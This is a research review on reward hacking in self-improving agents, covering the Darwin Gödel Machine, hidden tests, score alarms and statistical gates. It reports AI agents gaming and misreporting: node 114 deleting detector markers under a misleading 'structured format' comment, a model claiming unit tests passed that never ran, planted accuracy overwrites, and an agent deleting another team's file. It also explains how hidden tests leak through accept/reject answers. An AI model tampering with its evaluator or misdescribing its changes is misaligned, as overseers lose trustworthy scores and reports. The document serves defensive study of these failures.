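# Detecting Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Agents: Hidden Tests, Score Alarms and Checks on Access to the Evaluator

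## How a self-improving agent can score higher without getting better

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes parts of itself, measures whether each change helped, and builds on the changes that did. In many such systems, the language model stays fixed and the agent changes its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model carry out tasks. Rewriting a harness takes far less computation than training a new model, and it can change benchmark scores substantially.

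Self-improving systems favour whatever scores well, but a score can rise without the agent getting better. Reward hacking usually means raising the measured score without the improvement it should represent. The term covers accidental hacks as well as deliberate ones, and a loop that keeps high scores will keep both just as readily.

### The improvement loop

Most of these systems run some version of the following cycle.

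1. A proposer, which is a model or agent, reads the current harness and the records of earlier attempts, and writes a change. It may be the same model that does the tasks or a stronger one.
2. The changed version, or candidate, attempts a set of tasks.
3. The evaluator turns those attempts into a score. "Evaluator" here means everything that produces the score: test cases, answer keys, scoring code and the records of results.
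4. A gate, which is a rule for accepting changes, decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the best version accepted so far.
5. The system files the candidate's code, logs and score in its history, and the proposer starts again.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the standard version of this loop. The loop returns the harness with the highest average score on the search tasks out of all versions tried, including the original, so the winning score can never be lower than the starting score. With a little noise in the scoring, the best score on record will climb even if every change was worthless, so a rising curve is weak evidence of progress.

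### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a much-discussed system of this kind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built it at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so the DGM uses benchmark results instead.

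The system began as a single coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent can rewrite its own Python code, including its tools and workflow, but it cannot change the underlying language model or the rules that govern the search. In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes a feature that it lacks. It is then given the proposal as a coding task and implements the feature in its own codebase. This produces a new agent, which the system then runs on the benchmark.

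The DGM keeps an archive rather than a single incumbent, and adds every version that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted the search to be able to continue through drops in score, and it did. The best agent of the main run descended from two versions that had scored below their own parents.

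That run used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from Python projects. Because a full evaluation is expensive, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. Only an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140. After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

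### The removed markers

The paper's appendix describes a smaller run with a different goal. When the context grew very long, the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its output as plain text without calling any tool. In one log it reported that six unit tests had passed, though none had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, explains that such logs then became part of the agent's context, and the agent went on as though its code had passed.

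Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to fix this. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool use. If it managed that, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

To detect invented tool calls, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a real tool ran, and the detector searched the model's own plain text for those markers. A marker there meant that the model had imitated a tool call without making one. The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves, and they had instructions to leave the markers alone.

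One version, node 114 in the archive, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its last change deleted the lines that wrote the markers and logged the same information (tool name, input, result) under new field names. A comment in the code described this as a switch to a "structured format", so anyone reading only the comment would take the edit for routine tidying. The agent now had no markers to copy when it invented a tool call, so the detector found nothing, even though the underlying problem remained.

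Node 96, by contrast, made a real fix but scored 1.67, lower than the fake one. Its longer lineage first improved the logging and then tried several remedies, including removing invented tool calls from the text. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial but honest fix. That seems fair, since removing false text stops it from misleading the agent, but this kind of filter also removes what the detector looks for, so it can be hard to distinguish from a hack.

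Hiding the detector helped somewhat, as Zhang and colleagues saw more hacking when the agents could read it. But the hidden detector relied on markers produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit, so it could defeat the detector by no longer producing them. Sakana AI credits the discovery of this hack to the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every change.

### Five causes of a higher score

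Marker removal can raise an agent's score without improving the agent. It helps to distinguish five causes of such increases, because a check that catches one can be useless against another.

A higher score may mean that the agent really has improved. In the main DGM run, one change replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a single exact piece of text, and many later versions built on that change. Tests on another benchmark and with another model suggest that the DGM's gains were partly real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had not been tested on during the search, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during the search, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample, and the original solved 19.0%.

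The change may have tampered with the evaluator or exposed its contents to the agent. Evaluator tampering means changing how a result is computed, recorded or reported, as node 114 did. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a two-line edit, buried in an otherwise harmless change, that overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before it is saved. Leakage means that the agent obtains test cases, answers or hidden scores that it should not have, which makes the score worthless even when the scoring code works correctly.

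The change may fit quirks of the particular test cases, even though the agent breaks no rule and the evaluator runs as designed. In several of the loops that Ding and colleagues studied, the agent found that the same answer option kept turning out correct on a mathematics benchmark and wrote that into the harness. The DGM's Polyglot figures may contain a milder case. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Some of the 7.5-point difference may come from fitting and some from luck, but these two figures alone are not enough to separate the two.

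Extra compute is a fourth cause. A harness that samples five answers and takes a majority vote will often beat one that samples once, but the old harness might do so too if someone ran it five times. The DGM's discoveries include making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. Whether that counts as improvement depends on who pays for the extra compute. It also makes the transfer results slightly weaker evidence of improvement, since repeated attempts help on any benchmark and with any model. Transfer is evidence against fitting to the original benchmark or model, but the gain could still come from extra compute.

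The last cause is chance. Suppose a loop produces 80 versions of identical ability, each with a 40% chance of solving any task, and scores each on 60 tasks. The standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6.3 percentage points, so the best of the 80 will typically score near 55%, an apparent gain of 15 points with no change in ability. Real benchmark scores are less noisy, because agents solve easy tasks nearly every time and hard ones nearly never, but picking the highest score always favours versions that were lucky. The DGM's staged scoring reduces the problem by testing top candidates on 140 more tasks, but doesn't remove it, because the 200-task score still includes the 60 tasks used to select them.

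A single change can combine several of these. Across 21 settings with significant gains, Ding and colleagues attribute on average 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra compute.

### Why a kept hack matters more in a loop

An agent that cheats on a single task produces one wrong result, but in a self-improvement loop the cheat becomes part of the harness from which later versions start. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses something important, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In an archive like the DGM's, an inflated score makes a version more likely to become a parent, so the hack spreads to more descendants. In a system with one incumbent, an inflated score raises the score that new candidates must beat. Had node 114 been the incumbent, no honest candidate could have beaten it, because 2.0 was the maximum. The proposer also bases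 its next change on scores and logs that no longer describe what happened.

Some evidence suggests that this inheritance occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit the DGM's released runs and reported tampering in 63.1% of iterations. They report that some of it was introduced within the first ten iterations and was still present in the final best agents.

Discarding a hack may not stop later proposers from copying it if they can still read the record of it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted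 cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Vaid's agents worked in teams and were not rewriting their own harness, but the history that a proposer reads in an improvement loop is a similar shared record, and it usually includes the failures.

### How often agents cheat, and four ways to check

How much of this to expect depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the range, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable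 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1%). The test also counts cheating other than score-gaming, as in one scenario where an agent told to free disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

Even the lowest of these rates is less reassuring in a loop than in a single task. If each of 80 proposals independently had a 0.8% chance of containing a cheat, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 47%. At 4.1% per proposal, it would be over 95%. These are rough illustrations, because the tracker's scenarios are not harness edits and proposals in a real loop are not independent. The loop also selects among proposals, which favours cheats that raise the score.

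Researchers have tried four kinds of check. Hidden tests compare the public score, which the agent can see and optimise against, with a private score on hidden cases, and treat a gap as a warning. Score alarms flag results for inspection if they are unusual or should be impossible. Access controls record or block the agent's attempts to reach the evaluator. Human or model auditors read the proposed change or its run log and judge whether the gain is legitimate.

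Hidden tasks would have missed the hack at node 114, since the same disabled detector would have scored them. An alarm on perfect scores would have fired, but it would also fire for a genuine fix. Write protection on the marker code would have prevented the change if someone had realised beforehand that the markers were part of the evaluator. Reading the change did expose the hack, but the diff was only a few dozen lines long and someone was already watching that run for this problem.

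## Theory: what a score can prove after it has guided the search

A benchmark score is a fair estimate of ability when someone chooses an agent first and tests it afterwards. An improvement loop tests many candidates and then chooses among them by score, so the chosen agent's score is no longer a fair estimate. Most of the relevant mathematics is older than self-improving agents. It comes from research on people who run many analyses on one dataset, and on competitions whose entrants submit repeatedly to the same hidden test.

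### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a proposer writes 100 candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and the evaluator scores each with a standard error of 0.02. A pass rate near 50% on 625 tasks has about that standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 100 averages about 2.5 standard errors, so the top-scoring candidate will look about 0.05 better than the incumbent on average.

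This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.03 for 10 to 0.065 for 1,000. These figures assume independent errors. If all versions attempt the same tasks, an easy batch raises the incumbent's score too, so only the remaining differences contribute to the false gain. With a correlation of 0.75 between scores, the expected false gain halves.

Re-scoring the winner on fresh cases removes the bias. The first score was the candidate's true ability plus an error, and choosing the maximum favoured a large positive error. The error on the new cases is independent of that choice, so it averages zero whichever candidate won. The new score still has a standard error of 0.02, and the cases are no longer fresh once the loop has used them to choose a candidate. If the loop re-scores five equally good finalists and keeps the best, the winner's score is again about 0.023 too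 high on average. Fresh cases also don't correct for a broken evaluator, such as the disabled detector at the DGM's node 114.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured what share of the changes accepted by a simple gate do not help, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their agents rewrote their own harness for 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two models. A "greedy" gate accepted any candidate that beat the current version on examples from a fixed pool of 200. Averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model, 45.59% of the accepted updates were not improvements on held-out test data. The test set had only 300 examples, so noise probably made some helpful updates look unhelpful and some unhelpful ones look helpful. The greedy loops still ended an average of 23.6 percentage points above their starting score, because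 the good updates outweighed the bad ones.

### What visible evidence can tell apart

More cases reduce noise, but they don't help if good and bad candidates produce the same evidence. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, put a number on this problem. They studied agents that edit both a policy (a program that plays a game, for instance) and the tests that judge it. Consider a gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let P+ be the distribution of that evidence when the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P− the distribution when it is worse. Write α for the chance that the gate rejects a candidate of the first kind, and β for the chance that it accepts one of the second kind. Then

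α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P+, P−).

TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

To prove the bound, let R be the set of evidence on which the gate rejects. Then α = P+(R), and β = 1 − P−(R), since the gate accepts whatever it does not reject. Adding the two gives α + β = 1 − [P−(R) − P+(R)]. The bracketed term is the difference between the probabilities of R under P− and P+, so it cannot exceed the total variation between them. A gate that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of fixed gates, and the bound holds for the mixture because it holds for each of them. If the total variation is at most δ, then α + β ≥ 1 − δ, so at least one of the two error rates is at least (1 − δ)/2.

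For example, suppose the agent's own tests pass 98% of candidates that are no worse and 90% of those that are worse. If the gate sees only pass or fail, the total variation is 0.08 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.92. Accepting every candidate that passes reaches this minimum, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.90. If half of all proposals make the agent worse, about 48% of the accepted ones will too. Adding a second check that passes 95% of candidates that are no worse and 20% of those that are worse raises the total variation to at least 0.75 and lowers the minimum sum of errors to 0.25 or less.

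The inequality has limits, several of which Guo and colleagues point out. It doesn't show that evidence visible to the agent is always uninformative, or that their own remedy, a hidden audit called SEAL, is the only one or the smallest that would work. Extra evidence helps only if it separates the candidates in a way that matters for deployment. The same inequality applies to hidden evidence, which can be just as uninformative. The visible evidence usually includes the candidate's code, which exposed the hack at node 114. If the code settles whether the candidate is worse, the total variation is 1 and the bound is zero. The gate may still fail because nobody can work out what the code will do, but the inequality does not measure that limit on analysis.

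### Why a hidden test wears out

Hidden test cases provide evidence that the agent cannot tailor its changes to, at least at first. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this protection fades. A holdout set, meaning data kept back for testing, gives a valid estimate as long as the thing being tested does not depend on it. Once an analyst uses one result to decide what to try next, the next attempt depends on the holdout. Correcting for the number of attempts is easy if someone listed every candidate in advance, but an improvement loop has no such list because each proposal responds to earlier results.

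*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example in which even rejections leak enough information to defeat the test. The hidden test is one task drawn at random from N, and candidate j can solve only task j. Any candidate tested first has a 1/N chance of passing. But each rejection rules out one task, so after j − 1 rejections the next candidate passes with probability 1/(N − j + 1). One of the N candidates is certain to pass, even though each can solve only one of the N tasks and nobody revealed the hidden one.

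Larger hidden tests still leak information about their answers, only more slowly. For example, an agent with no relevant ability can score about 60% on a hidden test of 1,000 yes/no questions if a gate accepts any candidate that scores above 50%. The agent submits 100 candidates, each answering by a different random rule, such as a scrambled function of the question's wording. It then reverses the rules that the gate rejected and builds a final candidate that takes a majority vote of all 100. Each rule now agrees with the answer key about 51.3% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into the 60% score. On new questions, the final candidate would still score about 50%.

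### Counting what the answers reveal

The worst possible damage depends on how much the proposer has learned about the hidden cases. Suppose it has received k answers, each either "accept" or "reject". There are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one next candidate, provided any random numbers the proposer uses are fixed beforehand. So in principle, someone could list all 2^k next candidates before looking at the hidden cases.

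For any one candidate on that list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance of a misleading score. With n independent cases scored between 0 and 1, the score differs from its true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to any candidate on the list is at most the sum of the individual chances, 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives

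ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the next candidate's score is within ε of its true value, however the proposer used the answers. The method applies a more general theorem by Dwork and colleagues. If an analysis fails with probability at most β for each fixed input, and its input is one of |Y| possible outputs of earlier analyses, the whole procedure fails with probability at most |Y| × β.

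With 1,000 cases, 100 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.19. Limiting how many candidates the gate may accept lowers the bound, because fewer histories are possible. If the gate may accept at most 7 of the first 99 candidates, there are about 16 billion possible histories instead of 2^99, and the bound for the hundredth candidate is about 0.12. The table compares these with two other cases, using the same n and δ.

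| What the proposer has learned from the hidden cases | Possible histories | Bound on the next score's error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.04 |
| 99 accept/reject answers, at most 7 of them "accept" | about 2^34 | 0.12 |
| 100 accept/reject answers | 2^100 | 0.19 |
| 100 exact scores | about 2^997 | 0.59 |

The last row shows why a gate that reports exact private scores soon loses any useful guarantee. Even if the gate only answers accept or reject, bringing the bound for 100 answers down to 0.05 would take about 14,600 cases, more than most agent benchmarks contain.

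These figures depend on four assumptions. The cases must be independent draws from the population of tasks that matters. The proposer must learn nothing else about them, so any running times, error messages or log files it sees count as additional answers. The gate must enforce the limit of seven acceptances, because counting them afterwards would not justify the smaller bound. Finally, the evaluator must compute the intended score, which a candidate can prevent by tampering.

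The bound covers the worst case, and most proposers don't try to extract the answer key. But it is not far too pessimistic, since the majority-vote trick used 100 accept/reject answers to inflate a score by 0.10, about half the bound of 0.19.

### Giving fewer or less precise answers

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a rule for competition leaderboards that makes most submissions nearly harmless. The rule tracks the best score so far and uses a step size η. If a new submission beats the best score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a substantial improvement.

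The proof again counts possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can rise by η only about 1/η times. A list of when each rise happened and the new best score describes the entire history. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 submissions, this list takes about 223 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for one accept/reject answer per submission. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the error in the best score is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, which shows every score to limited precision, the worst-case error grows with √k. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n).

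The Ladder can do this because it accurately tracks only the best score and gives no estimate for submissions that fail to beat it. A method that must answer arbitrary questions about the data needs more cases. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of research, the number of cases must then grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, at least for any method that runs in reasonable time.

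Dwork and colleagues propose another rule, Thresholdout, which fits a loop with public and private cases quite naturally.

1. The proposer submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, such as 0.01, the algorithm returns the public score, which the proposer could have computed anyway.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the private score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
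4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single private case. In theory, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them reveal overfitting. But with the noise level from the main theorem, answering 100 questions to an accuracy of 0.1, with up to seven revealing overfitting, takes more than a million private cases. For a benchmark with a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, the simple counting argument gives the stronger guarantee.

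Parallel agents make the problem of reusing a hidden test worse. If each agent has its own Ladder on the same test and they share what they learn, they resemble one entrant with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed to keep the Ladder's error within ε is then roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts.

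In practice, errors can be much smaller than in these worst cases. When Blum and Hardt replayed submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ordinary leaderboard's errors were generally within normal statistical variation. This is only mildly reassuring, because an automated loop can submit far more often than human entrants do.

### Gates with an error budget

Another approach is to set a limit in advance on the risk of a bad acceptance over the whole run, and to divide that risk among the gate's decisions. Lu gives the general principle. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the gate's i-th decision accepts a bad candidate with probability at most δᵢ. Then the chance of any bad acceptance in the run is at most the sum of all the δᵢ. The decisions need not be independent, but the sum must include those that rejected a candidate, since the gate could have made a mistake there too.

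Lu also gives a rule that meets this condition. Before each decision, the system fixes the candidate, the number of test cases m and the smallest gain τ that it wants. It then runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same m fresh cases and takes the difference in score on each, which lies between −1 and 1. It accepts only if the average difference exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δᵢ) / m).

The term b allows for mismatch between the test and deployment. It must be large enough that the expected gain on the test exceeds the true gain in deployment by at most b. If the true gain is τ or less, the expected test gain is then at most τ + b, so the gate can accept only if the measured gain exceeds its expected value by more than the square-root term. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most δᵢ.

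For a run of 100 decisions with a total risk of 5%, each decision gets δᵢ = 0.0005. Even with b and τ both zero and 1,000 fresh cases per decision, the candidate must beat the incumbent by more than 12 percentage points, and the run uses up 100,000 cases. Other tests can be more efficient than this simple rule, especially when the two versions agree on most tasks.

### The statistical Gödel machine

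*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same budgeting principle in a gate that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. Schmidhuber's original *Goedel Machines* required a proof, but this gate uses a statistical test of whether the candidate has a higher expected score than the incumbent. If the test on attempt k has a false acceptance rate of at most αₖ, and the αₖ add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the run never accepts a change that fails to improve the expected score, so the incumbent's expected score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will ever accept a change.

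If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, a system can set αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)] for attempt k, since these amounts never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00045. Failed attempts use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

The main version of the test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate in each paired comparison, multiplying the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/αₖ. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. Because this guarantee covers the whole series of bets, the system can check the stake after every case and stop early,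 which would invalidate an ordinary fixed-size test.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a small numerical problem where they knew the true value of every configuration. A quick gate that used only eight paired cases accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate accepted none in 2,000 runs. Its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick gate, but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. At a stricter accuracy requirement, neither gate made errors and both ended with the same score, so the extra evaluations did not improve the result.

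The budgeted gate compares less favourably with a plain 5% test on every candidate. In the first numerical problem, the plain test also made no errors, used slightly fewer resources and finished marginally higher. In simulations with small improvements, the plain test accepted 1.30 useful changes per run, while the budgeted gate accepted 0.32. The budget did reduce the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that neither helped nor harmed.

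Confirming a small gain takes a lot of data. The simplest test in *Statistical Gödel Machines* needs about 13,000 paired cases for an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 5 percentage points on the tenth attempt. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, with a pool of only 200 examples, one version of the gate never accepted an update, and another accepted a total of three across 30 runs of 30 rounds each.

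### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, which is a looser goal than Wu and colleagues' limit on the chance of accepting even one. Because a few mistakes are acceptable among many good updates, each acceptance lets the gate be less strict later. TRUST also allows small losses. In their experiments, only 2.78% of accepted updates failed to improve the test score. The average final gain was 24.8 percentage points, just 1.2 points more than with the greedy gate, which accepted many bad updates.

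The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it ensures only that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted updates lose 10 percentage points or more. When the gate draws a case it has used before, it requires slightly stronger evidence to offset the bias from earlier feedback, and the theorem holds if this correction is large enough. They chose a correction worth 2 percentage points and acknowledge that they cannot calculate the right value from data, so the guarantee depends on their estimate. The worst-case bound on the bias in a single candidate's score after 30 accept/reject answers on 200 cases is about 25 points, though the real bias is probably far smaller.

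### Assumptions that practical systems break

Working systems rarely have fresh cases for every decision. The DGM reused its tasks throughout the search. Even if it had hidden the first 60 tasks and returned only accept or reject, the bound after 80 answers would be 0.70, which is too loose to be useful. Software issues from the same project are also unlikely to be independent, so 60 tasks may carry less information than the formula assumes.

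SEAL, the hidden audit that Guo and colleagues built, comes closer because the agent learns only whether the audit accepted its change. But the audit reuses the same cases every round, which Lu points out does not meet the condition for the error budget. The counting argument still applies, and it is fairly reassuring for a run of ten rounds, because ten accept-or-reject answers allow only 1,024 possible histories.

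Some systems draw cases at random from a fixed pool. Wu and colleagues prove that their test remains valid if it makes new random draws after the candidate is fixed, even when some cases recur. But the test shows improvement only on that pool. A harness that has memorized answers from the pool scores higher on it, so the gate can correctly accept a change that is useless elsewhere.

They also assume that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the hidden data, the code for the statistical test or the record of how much error budget remains. Node 114 broke this assumption. Under Lu's rule, a compromised evaluator makes the required allowance b very large, and testing with that evaluator cannot reveal how large. Lu gives the extreme case of a measure that always reports a gain of 1 when the true change is a loss of 1. If the system sets b to zero, every additional case increases the statistical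 confidence in the wrong answer. With the correct allowance of 2, the gate rejects everything, because the test cannot produce a score difference that large.

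## Experiments that compare the visible score with a hidden one

Several groups have measured how misleading scores are in practice by letting an agent optimise a public score and then scoring its work on a test it could not see. In these experiments, the hidden score has no influence on which versions the agent keeps.

### Public gains that did not carry over

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies this comparison to an optimisation loop. The team later reprinted it in full with a larger benchmark, *SpecBench*. Their agents improved code for a given task rather than their own harness, but the loop was similar. At each step, the agent proposed edits, ran the public evaluation and chose which version to build on.

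Most of the tasks (43) came from KernelBench, where the agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speedup when run alone. For the hidden score, Zhao and colleagues put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, which asks for programs that find good solutions to scheduling, packing and similar problems. The public score for these tasks used a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score used the full private set.

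A run counted as reward hacking if its public score improved but its hidden score did not, or if its kernel failed the hidden evaluation altogether. Each of three models ran in five configurations, one plain and four with some form of self-critique, with three runs of 100 steps per task. Overall, 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs improved the public score without a real gain.

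In the plain configuration, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%, against 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5) but the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%, against 43.3% for Gemini and 33.3% for Claude). The ALE-Bench ranking could easily be due to chance, since it rests on only ten problems and the margins of error are as large as 19 points.

On KernelBench, the reported figure for reward hacking rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls this figure the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes it as the gap between public success and real success. If the gap is one success rate minus the other, a task that improved only on the hidden score cancels out a task that improved only on the public score, which may be why 57.8% is well below the hacking rates above. Either way, the later steps added public gains much faster than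 real ones. More self-modification does not always have this effect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of kernel test on successive versions of a self-rewriting agent, and the hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%.

A kernel can fail this test without being a hack. If it accounts for 2% of training time, making it twice as fast cuts the total by only 1%, and a little timing noise can turn that into a measured slowdown. The test also misses some hacks, because a kernel whose speedup is mostly fake still passes if training gets even slightly faster.

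*FastKernels*, a benchmark that puts kernels into complete production models, shows how large the part of such a gap that doesn't come from hacking can be. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested kernels in isolation, with checks for reward hacking, and four of their five agents achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times. In complete models, the best average was 1.25 times. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install a set of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. Of the kernels they had to remove and whose failure they could explain, 86% either conflicted with the compilation software or crashed on input shapes that the isolated test had never produced. These are ordinary integration problems, but the hacking rule for KernelBench would count many of them as hacks.

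### Asking the agent to review its own work

Zhao and colleagues also tested a form of self-critique they call retrospection. The model receives the history of the run, including code changes and scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If the answer is yes, later prompts include a warning. The public score still guides the search, and nothing forces the agent to abandon a suspicious version.

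In three configurations, the review happened after each step with a probability of 10%, 15% or 20%. In the fourth, it happened whenever the public score beat its previous best. The abstract describes this trigger as a significant jump, but the method section mentions no minimum size for the jump. The table gives the hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
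|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the settings cut the rate by 17 and 19 points. But reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and there is no clear reason why only the middle frequency would work. On ALE-Bench, reviewing each new best score raised the rate by about 21 points. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean more real progress, because a run that loses its public gain and finds nothing better is no longer counted either.

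Self-review did no better in *BAITBENCH*, where Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three synthetic data-modelling tasks. They asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid when they logged it. Agents hacked in 56.3% of runs with this step and 55.6% without it. The agents probably noticed the shortcuts they exploited. In a separate analysis of runs that exploited a shortcut, a model judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of cases for six of the seven agents.

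### SpecBench: from single features to combinations

SpecBench bases both the visible and the hidden score on one written specification, whereas a kernel's speed and a model's training speed are different measurements. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000).

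The visible tests check the specified features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test needs all three in a single query. If s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of hidden tests passed, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test.

A reference program passes every test in both sets, so full marks with no gap are possible. Zhao and colleagues go too far in concluding that any positive gap reflects reward hacking, because a program can pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones just because the agent could not finish the job. A gap of zero doesn't prove quality either. On the C compiler task, some agents had no gap because their compilers did not work at all.

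They ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several models. Nearly all the models came close to full marks on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores because they passed more of the hidden tests, but no model closed the gap completely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies they tried.

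Longer tasks produced larger gaps. For each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). More search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

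Much of this looks like limited ability rather than cheating. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was to build each feature separately, with no shared way to pass information between them. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, and they do not consider this 65-point gap deliberate hacking. Limited ability would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps.

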